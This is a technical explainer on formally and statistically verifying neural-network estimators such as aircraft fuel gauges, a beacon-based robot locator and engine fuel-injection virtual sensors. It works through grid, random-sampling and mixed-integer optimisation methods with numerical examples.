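For fuel gauges, he gives a typical grid size of one million to ten million points, which is manageable. Even if each test took a thousand times as long as he assumes, ten million tests would take less than ten minutes. But 20 intervals per dimension is rather coarse. If pitch can vary by 10 degrees either way, each step is one degree. Halving every step in the five-dimensional grid would raise the number of points from 4.08 million to about 116 million.

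Placing the grid over states keeps the number of points manageable. The older gauge has nineteen network inputs, and a grid over all nineteen with the same 20 intervals per axis would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ points. The separate noise term also reduces the number of points, since the noise variables don't need their own axes. This makes the calculation possible, but the resulting bound is looser.

The time-delay gauge is much harder to verify. Zakrzewski notes that the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of delays. If five state variables could each take any value at the present instant and at four past instants, the grid would have 25 axes, more than in the last row of the table. A model that restricts how the state changes would exclude most of these combinations, but a rectangular grid has to include them all.

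### Testing at random points

*Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (Zakrzewski, 2004) replaces the grid with random samples. The engineer first chooses an acceptable error, such as 60 kg. Let p be the probability that the network's error at a randomly drawn state exceeds this limit. The program draws M states independently and tests the network at each one. If the error exceeds the limit at any of them, the network fails. If it never does, the engineer wants to conclude that p is very small.

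The derivation takes three steps. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all M tests pass with probability

(1 − p)^M

If p is at least ε, this probability is at most (1 − ε)^M. The engineer wants such a network to pass with a probability of at most δ, which requires (1 − ε)^M ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − ε) is negative, gives

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 299 samples. If all 299 random tests pass, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of draws would exceed the limit.

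Zakrzewski chose ε = δ = 10⁻⁹ because 10⁻⁹ is a typical limit on failure probability in civil aviation. With these values, the formula gives about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ samples. Testing them would take about 17 minutes at 20 million tests a second, or just under six hours at the slower rate he also considers, one million a second.

Requiring zero failures makes this feasible. The more general Chernoff bound limits how far the true failure rate can lie above the observed one, whatever the observed rate is. For the same ε and δ, it requires about 10¹⁹ samples, which would take over 300,000 years at one million a second. The number of samples grows with 1/ε² under the Chernoff bound but only with 1/ε when no failure occurs. In both cases, raising the confidence by reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ only doubles M.

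Zakrzewski suggests that if a network fails, the engineer can choose a new limit that includes the largest error found so far. For the absolute error, the formula still holds if the new limit is the largest error in the whole sample. More than a fraction ε of draws would exceed that limit only if all M samples had missed the worst ε of cases, which again has probability at most (1 − ε)^M.

M does not depend on the number of state variables, although each test takes somewhat longer with more of them. A program could therefore draw the noise at random along with the state, without needing a Lipschitz constant. The limit would then apply to most draws of state and noise, but a rare combination could still exceed it.

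δ limits the probability that a bad network would pass the tests, which is different from the probability that this particular network is bad. Calculating the latter requires an assumption about p before the tests, known as a *prior*. Zakrzewski works through the case in which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After M tests without a failure, the probability that p exceeds ε is (1 − ε)^(M+1), almost the same expression as before, and the expected value of p is 1/(M + 2).

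This prior is cautious because it treats a failure rate of 95 per cent as being as likely as one of 5 per cent. A prior that excludes all values of p above some α slightly reduces the number of samples needed, but the calculated probability that p is above α then stays at zero however many tests fail.

### What the random samples represent

The probability p depends on how the program draws the states. Zakrzewski draws them uniformly from the box and describes this as reflecting no prior knowledge of where the system will be. But an aircraft does not visit all states equally often. Suppose the box allows 10 degrees of pitch and roll either way, but the aircraft nearly always stays within 1 degree of level in both. That region makes up 1 per cent of the box. If the states with excessive errors fill a fraction 10⁻⁷ of the box and all lie in this region, and the aircraft is equally likely to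 be anywhere in the region, the probability of encountering them is 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the probability under uniform sampling of the whole box.

Zakrzewski recommends drawing test points from a distribution that matches how often the aircraft visits each region, where this is known. The formula for M stays the same. But rare attitudes then receive few tests, and a wrong fuel reading may matter most in an unusual manoeuvre. The formula also assumes independent draws, while successive states in flight are closely related, so a gauge that is wrong at one instant will probably still be wrong at the next.

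Zakrzewski also calls for random number generators with long enough sequences. Each sample needs one number per state variable, so 2.1 × 10¹⁰ samples of five variables use about 10¹¹ numbers. A generator that repeats after 2³² numbers, or about 4.3 billion, would run through its sequence more than twenty times. Zakrzewski recommends that one processor generate all the points when several share the work.

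He expected certification authorities to object to a statistical result, because software verification had traditionally been deterministic. He argued that the simulation model only approximates the aircraft, and that engineers usually express its error as a probability. A deterministic proof against such a model still leaves statistical uncertainty about the real gauge, so an additional probability of 10⁻⁹ would change only the amount of uncertainty. This seems reasonable as long as the additional probability describes real flights. He also compared the network to a sensor, since engineers already assess hardware reliability statistically. That comparison is weaker, because random noise in a sensor will probably be different the next time the aircraft is in the same state, but a fixed network will repeat its error whenever it receives the same readings.

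Random sampling also proves less in high dimensions, even though the number of samples required stays the same. A region that fills 1/M of the box has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none of M random samples. With 2.1 × 10¹⁰ samples and five variables, a region of this volume could span 0.9 per cent of each axis, which is 17 kg on a 2,000 kg fuel scale and 0.17 degrees on a 20-degree pitch scale. With twenty variables, it could span 30 per cent of every axis. With five variables, the same number of tests could instead form a grid with about 115 points per axis, and a Lipschitz constant would then bound the error everywhere between the points.

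## Sensor model and network as one optimisation problem: a robot between two beacons

Zakrzewski's grid method uses only a network's outputs at the test points and a limit on how fast those outputs can change. Its bounds are loose because it ignores most of the information in the weights. Sidrane and colleagues write the sensor model and the network, with all its weights, as constraints in one optimisation problem. A solver then searches for the state and noise values that produce the largest error. Because it searches over both, the method needs neither a grid nor a separate allowance for noise. Their first example is a robot that works out its position in a room from its distances to two beacons.

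The problem is a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), a mixed-integer program whose objective and constraints are all linear. A ReLU network fits this form exactly, but a sensor model with squares, roots or sines does not, so the first step is to replace each curve with straight lines.

### Straight lines above and below a curve

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues developed the algorithm for this step in *OVERT* (2021), originally to check that a neural network controlling a moving system keeps it out of unsafe states.

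OVERT first breaks a complicated formula into simple ones. If the robot is at (xᵣ, yᵣ) and a beacon at (x₁, y₁), the measured distance is

r₁ = √((xᵣ − x₁)² + (yᵣ − y₁)²) + ν₁

Three new variables split this into

p = (xᵣ − x₁)², q = (yᵣ − y₁)², d = p + q, r₁ = √d + ν₁

Each nonlinear function now has a single input, and OVERT bounds it from above and below. A square bends upwards, so a *chord*, the straight line between two points on the curve, lies above the curve between those points, and any tangent lies below it. A square root bends downwards, so the tangents lie above it and the chords below. A sine bends both ways, so OVERT splits its input range wherever the bend changes direction.

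More lines bring the bounds closer to the curve. OVERT places the lines to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. It finds these positions numerically, but a slightly wrong position only makes the bound looser, since a chord or tangent drawn elsewhere is still valid. It then shifts the upper bound up and the lower bound down by a small amount to guard against rounding errors.

In one example, Sidrane and colleagues bound x² between 1 and 15 with four line segments above and five below, which keeps the gap within 2 per cent of the function's range of 224. Four evenly spaced chords leave a gap of at most 3.1. The same gap matters more at short distances. If x is a distance in feet, then at 2.75 ft x² is 7.6 but the upper bound is 10.6, the square of 3.26 ft, so the gap adds 0.51 ft to the distance. At 13.25 ft, it adds only 0.12 ft.

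### A sensor that measures a square

The whole calculation fits on a page for a system with one state variable and one ReLU. Suppose x lies between 1 and 3, and a sensor measures its square with noise of at most 0.5 either way:

y = x² + ν

The network estimates x as

x̂ = ReLU(0.3y + 0.7)

The chord from x = 1 to x = 3 is 4x − 3, and the tangent at the midpoint is 4x − 4. The overapproximation therefore replaces the sensor equation with

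4x − 4 + ν ≤ y ≤ 4x − 3 + ν

Under these constraints, y is at least −0.5, so the ReLU's input is at least 0.55. The unit is therefore always active, and x̂ = 0.3y + 0.7.

The estimate is furthest above x when y is as large as possible:

x̂ − x ≤ 0.3(4x − 3 + 0.5) + 0.7 − x = 0.2x − 0.05

This is largest at x = 3, where it equals 0.55. The real sensor can produce that error, since with x = 3 and ν = 0.5 it reads 9.5 and the estimate is 3.55. The bound on over-reading is exact because the chord touches the curve at x = 3.

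For under-reading, y should be as small as possible:

x − x̂ ≤ x − 0.3(4x − 4 − 0.5) − 0.7 = 0.65 − 0.2x

This is largest at x = 1, where it equals 0.45. But that case relies on a reading of −0.5, and the real sensor never reads below 0.5. Putting x = 1 and ν = −0.5 into the true formula gives an estimate of 0.85, which is 0.15 too low. The worst underestimate must therefore lie between 0.15 and 0.45. Calculus shows that it is 0.283, at x = 5/3.

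Splitting the interval at 2 tightens the bound. The tangents at the midpoints of the two halves are 3x − 2.25 and 5x − 6.25, and with them the under-reading is at most 0.325, at x = 2. The true formula gives an error of 0.25 there, so the worst under-reading now lies between 0.25 and 0.325. Halving the pieces again continues the pattern:

| Equal pieces | Proven limit on under-reading | Excess over the true 0.283 |
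|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.294 | 0.010 |

The excess falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. The verified bound on the absolute error stays at 0.55 throughout, because over-reading is the larger error.

Zakrzewski's cones would need many more test points. The noise-free estimate changes by at most 1.8 per unit of x, so the error, which is the difference between the estimate and x, changes by at most 2.8 per unit. With test points only at x = 1 and x = 3, the cones and the noise term give a bound of 3.15. With 101 evenly spaced test points, the bound falls to 0.57. Testing that densely takes little compute only because there is a single state variable.

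The accuracy limit here is about 0.207. This is half the distance between 1 and √2, which can produce the same reading because their squares differ by 1. The network's worst error is 0.55, more than twice this limit, so it must sometimes return an impossible value. For example, it can return 3.55, although x cannot exceed 3. Capping the estimate at 3 would take one more ReLU and reduce the worst overestimate to about 0.32.

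### One binary variable for each ReLU

Most networks contain units that are on for some inputs and off for others. Let s be the weighted sum inside such a unit and t its output, and suppose that s always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Sidrane and colleagues use an encoding from an earlier verifier, MIPVerify, with one *binary variable* b that can only be 0 or 1:

t ≥ 0

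t ≥ s

t ≤ u·b

t ≤ s − l·(1 − b)

If b = 1, the last constraint becomes t ≤ s. Together with t ≥ s, this gives t = s, so the unit is on. If b = 0, the third constraint becomes t ≤ 0, so t is zero and the unit is off. The four linear constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

A solver begins by ignoring the requirement that b be a whole number, since linear problems without such requirements are quick to solve. The answer is an upper bound on the error, but it may be higher than the largest error actually possible. For example, if l = −2 and u = 3, the relaxed constraints allow t to be as large as 1.2 when s = 0, although the correct output is 0. The solver then picks a binary variable and makes two copies of the problem, one with b = 0 and one with b = 1. It solves the relaxed version of each and keeps splitting. Whenever a copy's upper bound is no higher than an error the solver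 has already found, it discards that copy and all the on-off patterns it contains.

Tight limits on s make the solver much faster. An older encoding replaces u and −l with one very large constant. With a constant of 100, the relaxed constraints would allow an output of 50 when s = 0, and the solver would have to split many more times before it could discard anything. Sidrane and colleagues calculate l and u for each unit in advance by minimising and maximising s under the relaxed constraints. A unit whose lower limit is positive, like the one in the example, needs no splitting.

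Chords need binary variables as well. Each chord lies above the square only between its own end points, so the program has to record which chord applies. One more binary variable gives the sign of the error, so that a single run covers over-reading and under-reading. The full problem is then

maximise |z − ẑ| subject to x in X, ν in N, y within the bounds on f(x, ν), and ẑ = NN(y)

This is the maximum defined earlier, with the straight-line bounds in place of f itself.

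### The robot's worst errors

In the robot example, the beacons stand at the two ends of one wall. Each measured distance has normally distributed noise. Sidrane and colleagues limit this noise to three standard deviations either way, a range that contains the noise in both readings 99.46 per cent of the time. The network receives the two distances and returns two coordinates.

Two runs of the solver, one per coordinate, gave verified error bounds of 3.95 ft for xᵣ and 3.96 ft for yᵣ. By Pythagoras, the estimated position is never more than about 5.6 ft from the true one for noise within the assumed limits. The real maximum may be lower, because the worst cases for the two coordinates need not occur together.

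Sidrane and colleagues also divided the floor into cells and solved both problems for each cell, which produced a map of the worst error at every position. For xᵣ, they compared the verified bounds with two lower bounds, one from random samples and one from running the solver's worst cases through the true distance formula. All three were close, so the straight lines had added little to the error. Random sampling came close partly because the problem is small, with only two coordinates and two noise variables. Random samples fall much further short for the fuel gauge, which has twelve noise variables.

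### Checking the error map against the geometry

According to Sidrane and colleagues, the error in xᵣ tends to be higher where yᵣ is small, and the error in yᵣ tends to be higher where yᵣ is large. They attribute this to the position of the beacons, since a small change in the measured distances corresponds to a larger change in xᵣ where yᵣ is small.

A short calculation can test this explanation. Put the beacons at (0, 0) and (L, 0), so that yᵣ is the robot's distance from their wall. Subtracting the squares of the two distances removes yᵣ and gives

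xᵣ = (r₁² − r₂² + L²) / (2L)

If each distance is wrong by at most a small amount e, the calculated xᵣ is wrong by up to about

e · (r₁ + r₂)/L

The sum r₁ + r₂ is smallest on the wall between the beacons and grows as the robot moves away. The error in xᵣ should therefore be larger where yᵣ is large.

The other coordinate behaves in the opposite way. When the robot is midway between the beacons, both distances equal r, and r² = (L/2)² + yᵣ². An error of e in both distances then shifts yᵣ by about e · r/yᵣ, which becomes very large near the wall. With beacons 10 ft apart and the robot midway between them, the figures are:

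| Distance from the beacons' wall | Largest error in xᵣ | Largest error in yᵣ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ft | 1.02e | 5.1e |
| 12 ft | 2.6e | 1.08e |

This is the reverse of the published account, which would be correct if yᵣ were measured from the opposite wall. But Sidrane and colleagues suggest adding beacons in the "upper corners" of the room, which implies that the existing ones are at the lower end. They have probably swapped the two coordinates or reversed the axis in their description. A network can also have large errors where the geometry is favourable if its training went badly there, but their explanation relies on the beacons and does not hold if these are at the lower end.

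The mistake doesn't affect the verified bounds, but the right remedy depends on what causes the errors. Sidrane and colleagues propose adding either beacons or training data from the difficult regions. More data cannot help where the beacon geometry causes the errors. In the 10 ft example, the distances to the beacons are 5 ft when the robot touches the wall and 5.1 ft when it is 1 ft away. If each measurement can be wrong by 0.05 ft either way, the two positions can produce the same readings, and no estimator can guarantee an error in yᵣ below 0.5 ft. Beacons on the opposite wall would make the two positions easy to tell apart. Calculating the accuracy limit for each cell of the map would show which errors come from the beacons and which from the network.

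### What limits the size of the problem

Every ReLU that might be either on or off adds a binary variable, which in the worst case doubles the solver's work. Sidrane and colleagues say their method cannot scale to the largest modern networks, with a million or more parameters.

The lines that bound the sensor model burden the solver less than the network does. In the OVERT experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough line segments to keep the relative error of each bound below 2 per cent, and found that the solver was much more sensitive to binary variables from the network than to those from the curves.

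Multiplication is more expensive, because OVERT can only bound functions of one variable. It has to rewrite a product of two positive variables as

u · v = exp(log u + log v)

after shifting and scaling both variables to keep them positive. One product becomes three curves, each with its own lines, and the gaps build up. If the upper bounds on the two logarithms are each too high by 0.02, the product can come out 4 per cent too high before the gap in the exponential is added.

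The pressure formula for the fuel tank multiplies the height of fuel above the sensor by ρa/c, which is constant as long as the density ρ and the acceleration a are fixed. If the density could vary, the formula would contain a product of two variables, and if the acceleration could vary too, a product of three. Sidrane and colleagues fix both in their fuel model, and expect verification to slow down if such constants varied.

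Leaving the curves as they are would probably be slower still. The OVERT paper compares its method with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear problems, on two systems controlled by small ReLU networks. For an inverted pendulum, OVERT took 77 seconds, while dReal had not finished after 12 hours. For a cart with a rotating weight, OVERT took 79 seconds and dReal about three and a half hours.

### Verifiers that split curves where needed

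OVERT fixes its lines before the solver starts. GenBaB, a newer method described in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), starts with very few lines and adds more only where the bound is too loose. It is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

The verifier encloses each nonlinear function between a lower and an upper line, then works backwards from the output until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. The worked example used the same kind of calculation to reach 0.2x − 0.05. These calculations run efficiently on graphics processors. If the bound does not prove the property, the verifier splits the range of one intermediate quantity in two and calculates new bounds for each part. To prove that under-reading in the example never exceeds 0.3, it could start with the bound of 0.45, split once to lower it to 0.325, and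 then split both halves to lower it to 0.294.

Earlier verifiers mostly split ReLUs, always at zero, because a ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero. A sine is still curved after a split, so the choice of split point matters. GenBaB calculates good split points in advance and stores them in a table. It can also split the inputs of functions with several variables, including products, which it bounds without converting them to logarithms. It chooses which quantity to split next by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound.

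The choice of which quantity to split mattered most. Shi and colleagues tested an image classifier with four layers of 100 sine units on 100 images that a simpler method had failed to verify. α,β-CROWN verified 4 images without splitting, and 9 when it split in the middle of the range and used an older rule to choose the quantity. The new rule for choosing the quantity raised this to 56, and better splitting points raised it to 60.

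Another test of GenBaB, on power grids, is closer to a sensor problem because it combines a network with physical equations. The network proposes how to run a set of power plants, and equations with sines, products and squares determine whether the plan breaks physical limits. One of the 23 cases had a counterexample, and GenBaB verified the other 22. It verified only 16 without splitting, and 21 when it split only the ReLUs using the new selection rule, so splitting other functions as well verified just one more case.

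The method has also done well in competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points and solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. A tool with the best result on all 24 regular benchmarks would have scored 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, and PyRAT third with 1,813.6. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

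The competition's old format for stating properties could not express nonlinear equations, so the designers of a power-grid benchmark had to build the equations into the network itself. A new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, supports nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks.

These tools should therefore be able to handle an inverse problem. The sensor equations would come before the network instead of after it, and the property would compare the network's output with part of the original state. But Shi and colleagues tested only image classifiers and the power-grid problem, and none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe combines a physical sensor model with an estimator.

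Two of the benchmarks come fairly close. One contains networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. Seven tools solved all 62 of its problems. But most of the properties concern small changes around recorded readings, and no forward model connects the readings with the true remaining life.

The other benchmark does have a forward model, a neural network that generates a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, with four further inputs that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the distance used to generate the image. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and most of this range is above the size that Sidrane and colleagues considered feasible for their method. The two best tools each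 solved 20 of the 21 problems, although each problem covers only a small range of distances and surroundings. For 12 of those 20, the answer was a counterexample.

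## An aircraft fuel gauge with nine pressure sensors

Sidrane and colleagues then applied the method they had used on the robot to an aircraft fuel gauge with twelve noisy readings. The gauge reports only the mass of fuel, but three other unknowns also affect its sensors.

### Four unknowns and twelve readings

The state consists of the fuel mass m, the roll φ, the pitch θ and the ambient air pressure P. The readings come from nine pressure sensors in the tank and three accelerometers, one for each axis of the aircraft. Each reading has its own normally distributed noise, so the solver has to search over four state variables and twelve noise variables.

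The pressure formula introduced earlier depends on h − s, the height of the fuel surface above the sensor. The sensor's own height s changes with the aircraft's angle. If the sensor sits at (x, y, z) when the aircraft is level, then

s = x sin φ − y sin θ cos φ + z cos θ cos φ

When the aircraft rolls by 5 degrees, a sensor 2 m out along the wing moves up or down by 2 m × sin 5°, or about 17 cm. With a fuel density of 800 kg/m³ and an acceleration of 10 m/s², 17 cm of fuel corresponds to about 1,400 pascals. The gauge therefore needs the aircraft's attitude to convert a pressure reading into a fuel level.

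The accelerometers provide this information. Apart from noise, their readings are

a sin φ, −a sin θ cos φ and a cos θ cos φ

Sidrane and colleagues write the third as an equivalent square root. If the total acceleration a is known and there is no noise, these readings determine the roll and pitch exactly.

### The network and two alternatives

The network takes the twelve readings and returns one number, the estimated mass. It has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 ReLUs, with 3,321 weights and constants in total. This is tiny by present standards, but the 108 ReLUs have about 3 × 10³² conceivable on-off patterns.

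Sidrane and colleagues compared the network with linear regression, which estimates the mass as a weighted sum of the readings, and with Bayesian sampling. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler, which steps through possible states and visits the more probable ones more often. For each mass they tested, the sampler ran 1,000 tuning steps and then drew 1,000 samples.

The network performed best overall. The sampler often came close to the true mass but sometimes failed to settle on an accurate value. It also averaged 26 seconds per query, more than four million times as long as the network's 6 microseconds. Taking fewer samples would reduce the difference, but even one of the sampler's 2,000 steps took about 13 milliseconds, roughly 2,000 times as long as the network needs for a complete estimate.

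This comparison covers only accuracy in tests. The same solver could have found a verified bound for the linear regression with less work, because a weighted sum needs no binary variables. That would have shown whether the network is also better in the worst case.

### Why the calculation has 7,488 cells

OVERT can enclose the sines, cosines and roots in the sensor model between straight lines. But no formula gives the height of the fuel surface in a real wing tank for a given volume, roll and pitch. Sidrane and colleagues therefore used a computer model of the tank to calculate two lookup tables, one for unloaded wings and one for fully loaded wings, and averaged the two heights.

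The tables divide the possible combinations of volume, roll and pitch into 7,488 cells, close to the 8,000 that 20 steps along each axis would give. The solver treats each cell as a separate optimisation problem, finding the cell's largest error over all permitted ambient pressures and noise values.

Preparing a problem for the solver also takes time, so Sidrane and colleagues calculated the two limits for each of the 108 ReLUs once for the whole domain, along with the straight lines for the sensor model. They then copied the problem for every cell and added that cell's limits on volume, roll and pitch. Calculating the ReLU limits separately in each of the 7,488 cells would have meant about 1.6 million small optimisations for the network alone.

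This saves preparation but can make each problem harder to solve. A ReLU that is always on in one cell may switch off elsewhere in the domain, so every copy still needs a binary variable for it.

Sidrane and colleagues took random samples and added the largest error they found as a constraint. This let the solver discard more branches from the start, and they observed further speedups of up to 16 per cent.

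With noise of up to three standard deviations, the whole calculation took 1.52 hours on five servers with 148 processor cores in total. Without noise, it took 0.718 hours, so adding twelve noise variables only about doubled the time. A grid with 20 intervals along each new axis would have multiplied the number of points by 21¹². The published time of 0.731 seconds per cell is the 1.52 hours divided by 7,488 cells. The program ran on fourteen threads, so if each thread worked on one cell at a time, a cell took about ten seconds.

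### The fuel surface inside a cell

Volume, roll and pitch can all vary within a cell, and in a real tank the fuel height would vary with them. Sidrane and colleagues restrict the height separately for each cell but do not specify whether they fix it at one value or let it range over an interval. The choice affects both the size of the bound and what it proves.

Suppose a model divides the fuel mass in a 2,000 kg tank into 20 cells of 100 kg each. If each cell has a single fuel height, the modelled fuel surface rises in jumps. Between two jumps the mass can change by 100 kg without changing the height, so even an ideal estimator could be wrong by 50 kg, or 2.5 per cent of a full tank. The proof would also omit the heights that each jump skips, which occur in the real tank.

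With an interval, the solver could combine the smallest mass in a cell with the greatest height. A network that was perfect for the real tank would then appear wrong by up to 100 kg, or 5 per cent. This bound would be looser, but it would also hold for the real tank if the interval contained every height that can occur in the cell.

A third option would be to interpolate between the table entries, as Zakrzewski did. But ordinary interpolation in three dimensions multiplies the variables together, and OVERT needs several curves for each product.

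One published result suggests that the solver used a single value for the height, not an interval. When Sidrane and colleagues ran the solver's worst cases through the original sensor model, the errors were close to the verified bounds. If the solver had been free to choose any height within an interval, a check using the height from the table would probably have given noticeably smaller errors in many cells. This is only indirect evidence, because the check may have reused the solver's heights.

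### The claims about grids and lookup tables

Sidrane and colleagues claim two advantages over the earlier grid method. Their method needs no grid over the states, and it compares the network with the true nonlinear model instead of an approximate lookup table. Both claims hold for the robot, whose sensor model consists of explicit formulas, but neither fully holds for the fuel gauge.

They acknowledge that the tables require them to use a grid in this case. But their grid has only three axes, and the solver covers all of each cell, so the proof does not need a Lipschitz constant to fill gaps between test points. A grid of points over all sixteen state and noise variables, with 20 intervals each, would have about 10²¹ points. The number of cells would still grow exponentially if the tables needed more inputs, such as wing bending.

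The second claim is weaker. The sensor heights, pressures and accelerations come from formulas, but the height of the fuel comes from tables that Sidrane and colleagues treat as correct. An error in the tables would affect both the verified bound and the check against the original sensor model, so the two could agree closely even if the tables were wrong. The newer calculation has no separate allowance for model errors, whereas *EP 1250648 B1*, a European patent on the grid method, includes limits on both model errors and sensor noise.

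### Errors of up to 15 per cent

The largest verified error is about 15 per cent. In most cells, the bound is between 5 and 10 per cent at every noise level.

The paper's text does not specify what these are percentages of. They are probably percentages of a full tank, because the solver maximises the error in mass, and an error relative to the remaining fuel would grow without limit as the tank emptied. The distinction matters a great deal to a pilot who is low on fuel. With 200 kg left in a 2,000 kg tank, a 15 per cent bound allows an error of up to 300 kg if it refers to capacity, but only 30 kg if it refers to the remaining fuel.

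Sidrane and colleagues leave the user to decide what error is acceptable. They suggest using a map of the error bound over roll and pitch to set a safe lower limit on the remaining fuel, and therefore on the aircraft's range. For example, if the gauge shows 800 kg and the bound at the current attitude is 100 kg, at least 700 kg remains. With a single bound of 300 kg for all attitudes, the pilot could count on only 500 kg.

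They also calculate what fraction of the domain has a verified error below a given threshold. This fraction weights every part of the domain equally, so it is not the fraction of flying time during which the gauge is that accurate.

### What random sampling missed

For comparison, Sidrane and colleagues drew 63,000 random samples for each range of fuel mass. The largest sampled errors were far below the verified bounds. Most of this gap arose because the samples missed the worst cases, not because the straight lines made the bounds too high. The solver's own worst cases produced errors close to the bounds in the original sensor model.

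They attribute this to the twelve dimensions of noise and to there being more state variables than in the robot example. Suppose an error near the maximum requires every noise value to lie in the tenth of its range at one particular end. A uniform random sample meets this condition with probability 10⁻¹², so 63,000 samples would almost certainly miss it.

But noise may explain only part of the gap. If the bounds hardly rise when the noise box becomes three times as wide, large errors don't require extreme noise. The samples must then also have missed rare combinations of mass, roll, pitch and ambient pressure. That is plausible because 63,000 points in four dimensions are only about as dense as a grid with 16 values per variable, and the error may have narrow peaks between the sampled points.

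### Where the error comes from

Sensor noise is probably not the main source of the error either. If it were, a box three times as wide should produce much larger errors. The range of 5 to 10 per cent is broad enough to hide some effect of noise, but three other causes could produce errors without any noise.

The first is the network, which may not have learned accurately enough how the readings relate to mass. If so, a larger network or more training could reduce the error.

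Different states can also produce identical readings. Suppose all nine pressure sensors are submerged. Another 10 cm of fuel adds 800 pascals to every reading, and an 800-pascal drop in ambient pressure cancels this. Near sea level, ambient pressure falls by about that much in a 70 m climb. If the fuel surface has an area of 2 m², the extra 10 cm has a mass of 160 kg, and no estimator could detect it from these twelve readings. A sensor above the fuel removes the ambiguity because it measures ambient pressure directly. The size of this error therefore depends on where the highest sensor sits and how much ambient pressure can vary.

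The lookup tables are the third possible cause. In the example with 20 steps, they alone added 2.5 to 5 per cent, which would be a large part of a 5 to 10 per cent bound. Their actual contribution depends on the number of volume steps, and a finer table would reduce it without changing the network or the sensors.

Sidrane and colleagues did not compute the accuracy limit with zero noise. Doing so would help separate the first cause from the other two.

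### A box in twelve dimensions

The proof covers only noise within the chosen noise box. A normally distributed noise value lies within three standard deviations of zero with a probability of 0.9973. The twelve noise values are independent, so all of them lie within their limits with a probability of

0.9973¹² = 0.9681

| Limit on each noise value | One value within it | All twelve within it | Running time |
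|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 68.27% | 1.02% | 1.172 hours |
| 2 standard deviations | 95.45% | 57.12% | 1.344 hours |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.73% | 96.81% | 1.520 hours |

The published figure of 57.12 per cent becomes 57.19 per cent with less rounding. The smallest box covers hardly any of the noise the gauge would encounter, even though each sensor stays within its limit about two thirds of the time.

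The theorem does not cover the 3.19 per cent of noise draws that fall outside the largest box. If the gauge took one reading per second, with independent noise each time, that would be about two readings a minute. Their errors need not be large, because the network's output changes continuously and many of these readings are only just outside the box. For any state in the domain, the probability that the error stays within the bound is at least 96.81 per cent and may be much higher.

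The box is also too large, because its corners represent extremely improbable noise. At a corner, all twelve values are three standard deviations from zero, so the corner is 3√12, or about 10.4, standard deviations from the centre. Random noise falls at least that far from the centre with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A ball with a radius of 4.75 standard deviations would contain the same 96.81 per cent of noise draws as the box.

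For example, suppose that an error of one standard deviation in any reading changes the estimate by 1 kg, and that these changes add up. At the worst corner of the box, the noise changes the estimate by 36 kg, but 96.81 per cent of noise draws change it by less than 7.5 kg. A draw in which one sensor is off by four standard deviations and the others are exact lies outside the box, although it changes the estimate by only 4 kg.

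Boxes suit solvers for linear problems because an interval is the simplest linear constraint. A few more linear constraints could cut off the corners, such as a limit of 18 standard deviations on the sum of the twelve absolute noise values, which is half the sum at a corner. This would exclude about 0.02 per cent of noise draws and, in the example, halve the largest change from 36 kg to 18 kg.

A wider box would leave out less of the noise. To exclude no more than one draw in a billion, each limit would have to be about 6.5 standard deviations. The solver would need more time, but the bound might not rise much if it really depends so little on noise. The figure of 6.5 holds only if the noise still follows a normal distribution that far from zero, which is hard to confirm for a real sensor.

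### What the proof holds fixed

The theorem also depends on quantities that the solver was not allowed to vary:

| Quantity | In the proof | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel density | One constant | Changes with temperature and the type of fuel |
| Total acceleration | Exactly 10 m/s² | Changes in turns, climbs and gusts |
| Wing loading | Halfway between unloaded and fully loaded | Changes with lift and the weight of the fuel |
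| Sensors | All twelve work | A sensor can drift or fail |
| Fuel surface | Flat and still | The fuel can slosh |

A variable wing loading would add a product to the model, as would a variable density or acceleration. The loading affects the model only through the equal weights on the two tables, and if it could vary, it would multiply the difference between the two heights.

Assuming an acceleration of exactly 10 m/s² strictly excludes even steady, level flight, where acceleration is about 9.8 m/s². With fuel 0.5 m above a sensor, the true pressure would be about 80 pascals lower than in the model, and the vertical accelerometer would read 0.2 m/s² less. The theorem can still cover these readings if the noise box is wide enough to include these differences, but this leaves less room for actual noise.

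A steady turn with a 30-degree bank raises the total acceleration to about 11.3 m/s². If the turn is properly balanced, the fuel settles as it would in level flight, and the accelerometers measure acceleration in the same direction as in level flight. But the pressure from the same 0.5 m of fuel is about 530 pascals higher than in the model. The network receives the accelerometer readings, so it could in principle correct for this. But if its training data also used a constant 10 m/s², it had no examples from which to learn the correction, and the proof covers the turn only if the noise box contains the differences in all twelve readings at once.

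## Fuel injected into an engine: guarantees around recorded readings

The guarantee for the aircraft gauge depends on how accurate the model of the tank is. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) used recorded readings, each paired with the true quantity of fuel, instead of a forward model. With the car-parts maker Bosch, they trained a network on these readings to estimate how much fuel an injector delivers to an engine during a short interval. Engineers call such an estimator a *virtual sensor* or *soft sensor*.

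### A box around each recording

One sensor supplies a series of readings over the interval, and the second supplies only one because its value hardly changes in that time. The network has one hidden layer of only 32 ReLUs because it has to fit in an engine controller. Wong and colleagues scaled all inputs and outputs to between 0 and 1, trained the network on 20,000 recordings and tested it on another 1,000.

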